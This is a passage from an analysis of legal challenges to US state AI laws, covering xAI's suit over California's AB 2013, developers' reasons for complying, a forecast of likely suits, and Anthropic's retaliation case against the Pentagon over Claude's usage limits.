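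The formula does not explain xAI's suit over AB 2013 very well, since a general summary costs little to publish. The suit makes more sense if xAI thinks California will demand valuable secrets, or if xAI wants a precedent against disclosure rules in general. Such a precedent would be worth the combined cost of complying with all the laws it prevented, so even a small chance of winning one could justify the legal fees.

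None of the figures includes the harm to the public from delay. Rashkovich warns in Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while models rapidly become more capable. A developer might release several generations of models in two and a half years, and by the time the state received a report on the first, it might be of little use.

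### Why most developers have not sued

Most large developers have so far complied with the new laws. They rarely explain why they chose not to sue, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork.

Some AI companies support the rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in Illinois, or at least prefer them to the alternatives. For a company that already had a safety framework, the law costs little and makes less careful rivals do the same work.

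Suing could also hurt a developer's reputation, because a company that tells customers its models are safe would find it awkward to explain why it asked a judge to let it hide its risk assessments. xAI seems less worried about this, perhaps because opposing regulation is part of Elon Musk's public image.

A lost case can also hurt the whole industry. If the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013 under a lenient test, every state in the circuit will find it easier to defend similar disclosure rules. A careful developer might wait for a badly drafted law that would make a better test case. Meanwhile, it can let xAI pay for the current appeal, which will set a precedent for everyone.

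The likeliest next suits, on this reasoning, are these:

| Rule | Likely plaintiff | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| A state-written warning on chatbots | NetChoice | Between signing and the start date |
| A limit on what chatbots or image generators produce | xAI, perhaps with federal support | Soon after signing, given what happened in Minnesota |
| Published risk summaries under the frontier laws | xAI, if anyone | After the Ninth Circuit rules on AB 2013 |
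| Illinois's outside audit | Uncertain | Not before 2027 |
| A license to post model weights | Researchers or developers of open models | As soon as a state passes one |

One large fine could change this forecast. A developer that supports SB 53 in general might still argue that the law is unconstitutional if California demanded $1 million over a sentence in the developer's safety framework.

### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

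Anthropic has used the First Amendment to defend its own safety limits against the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company's contracts barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

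Anthropic's speech claim is for retaliation. A company making such a claim has to show that the government punished it for protected speech, but not that any law is invalid. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers government contractors. The government may prefer another supplier for practical reasons, so these cases depend heavily on evidence of motive.

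Anthropic has lost in one court and won in another. On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

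On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

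The dispute suggests that speech rights can protect a developer's own safety limits as well as help companies avoid safety rules. A developer that refuses some uses of its model needs protection from officials who dislike the refusal. But if Anthropic wins a broad ruling that a developer's terms of use are protected speech, another developer could cite it against a state that required safer terms. A ruling that only barred the government from punishing a developer for its public statements would be much less useful against safety laws.

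### How cases end without a judgment

Many challenges end in a political compromise. NetChoice sued Maine in 2009 over a law on young people's data, and the state later repealed it. More recently, Colorado rewrote its AI discrimination law, California agreed not to enforce parts of its content-moderation law, and Minnesota shortened its social media warning, each after a company or trade group sued.

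Bloomberg Law's *Ups and Downs for Child Online Privacy Patchwork YTD* (2025) found that many states amend a challenged law and try again. That can lead to a second suit, as it did in Arkansas, where a judge struck down an age-verification law in March 2025 and blocked its replacement in April 2026.

The threat of a suit can also weaken a bill before it passes. Szabo told Pluribus News that NetChoice first tries to "advise and deter" legislators and sues only as a last resort. At a Maryland hearing in 2024, he warned a committee that an unconstitutional law "will protect zero children". The chairman, C.T. Wilson, replied that he would "take an ass-whooping in court" but not in his own committee. Maryland passed its children's online safety law anyway, and NetChoice sued the following year.

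Other legislators may back down for fear of a lawsuit, but it is hard to tell how often, because counts of lawsuits leave out the clauses that legislatures removed to avoid one. Before New York dropped the audit requirement from its RAISE Act, for example, companies may have threatened to sue, or they may have persuaded lawmakers that audits would cost too much.
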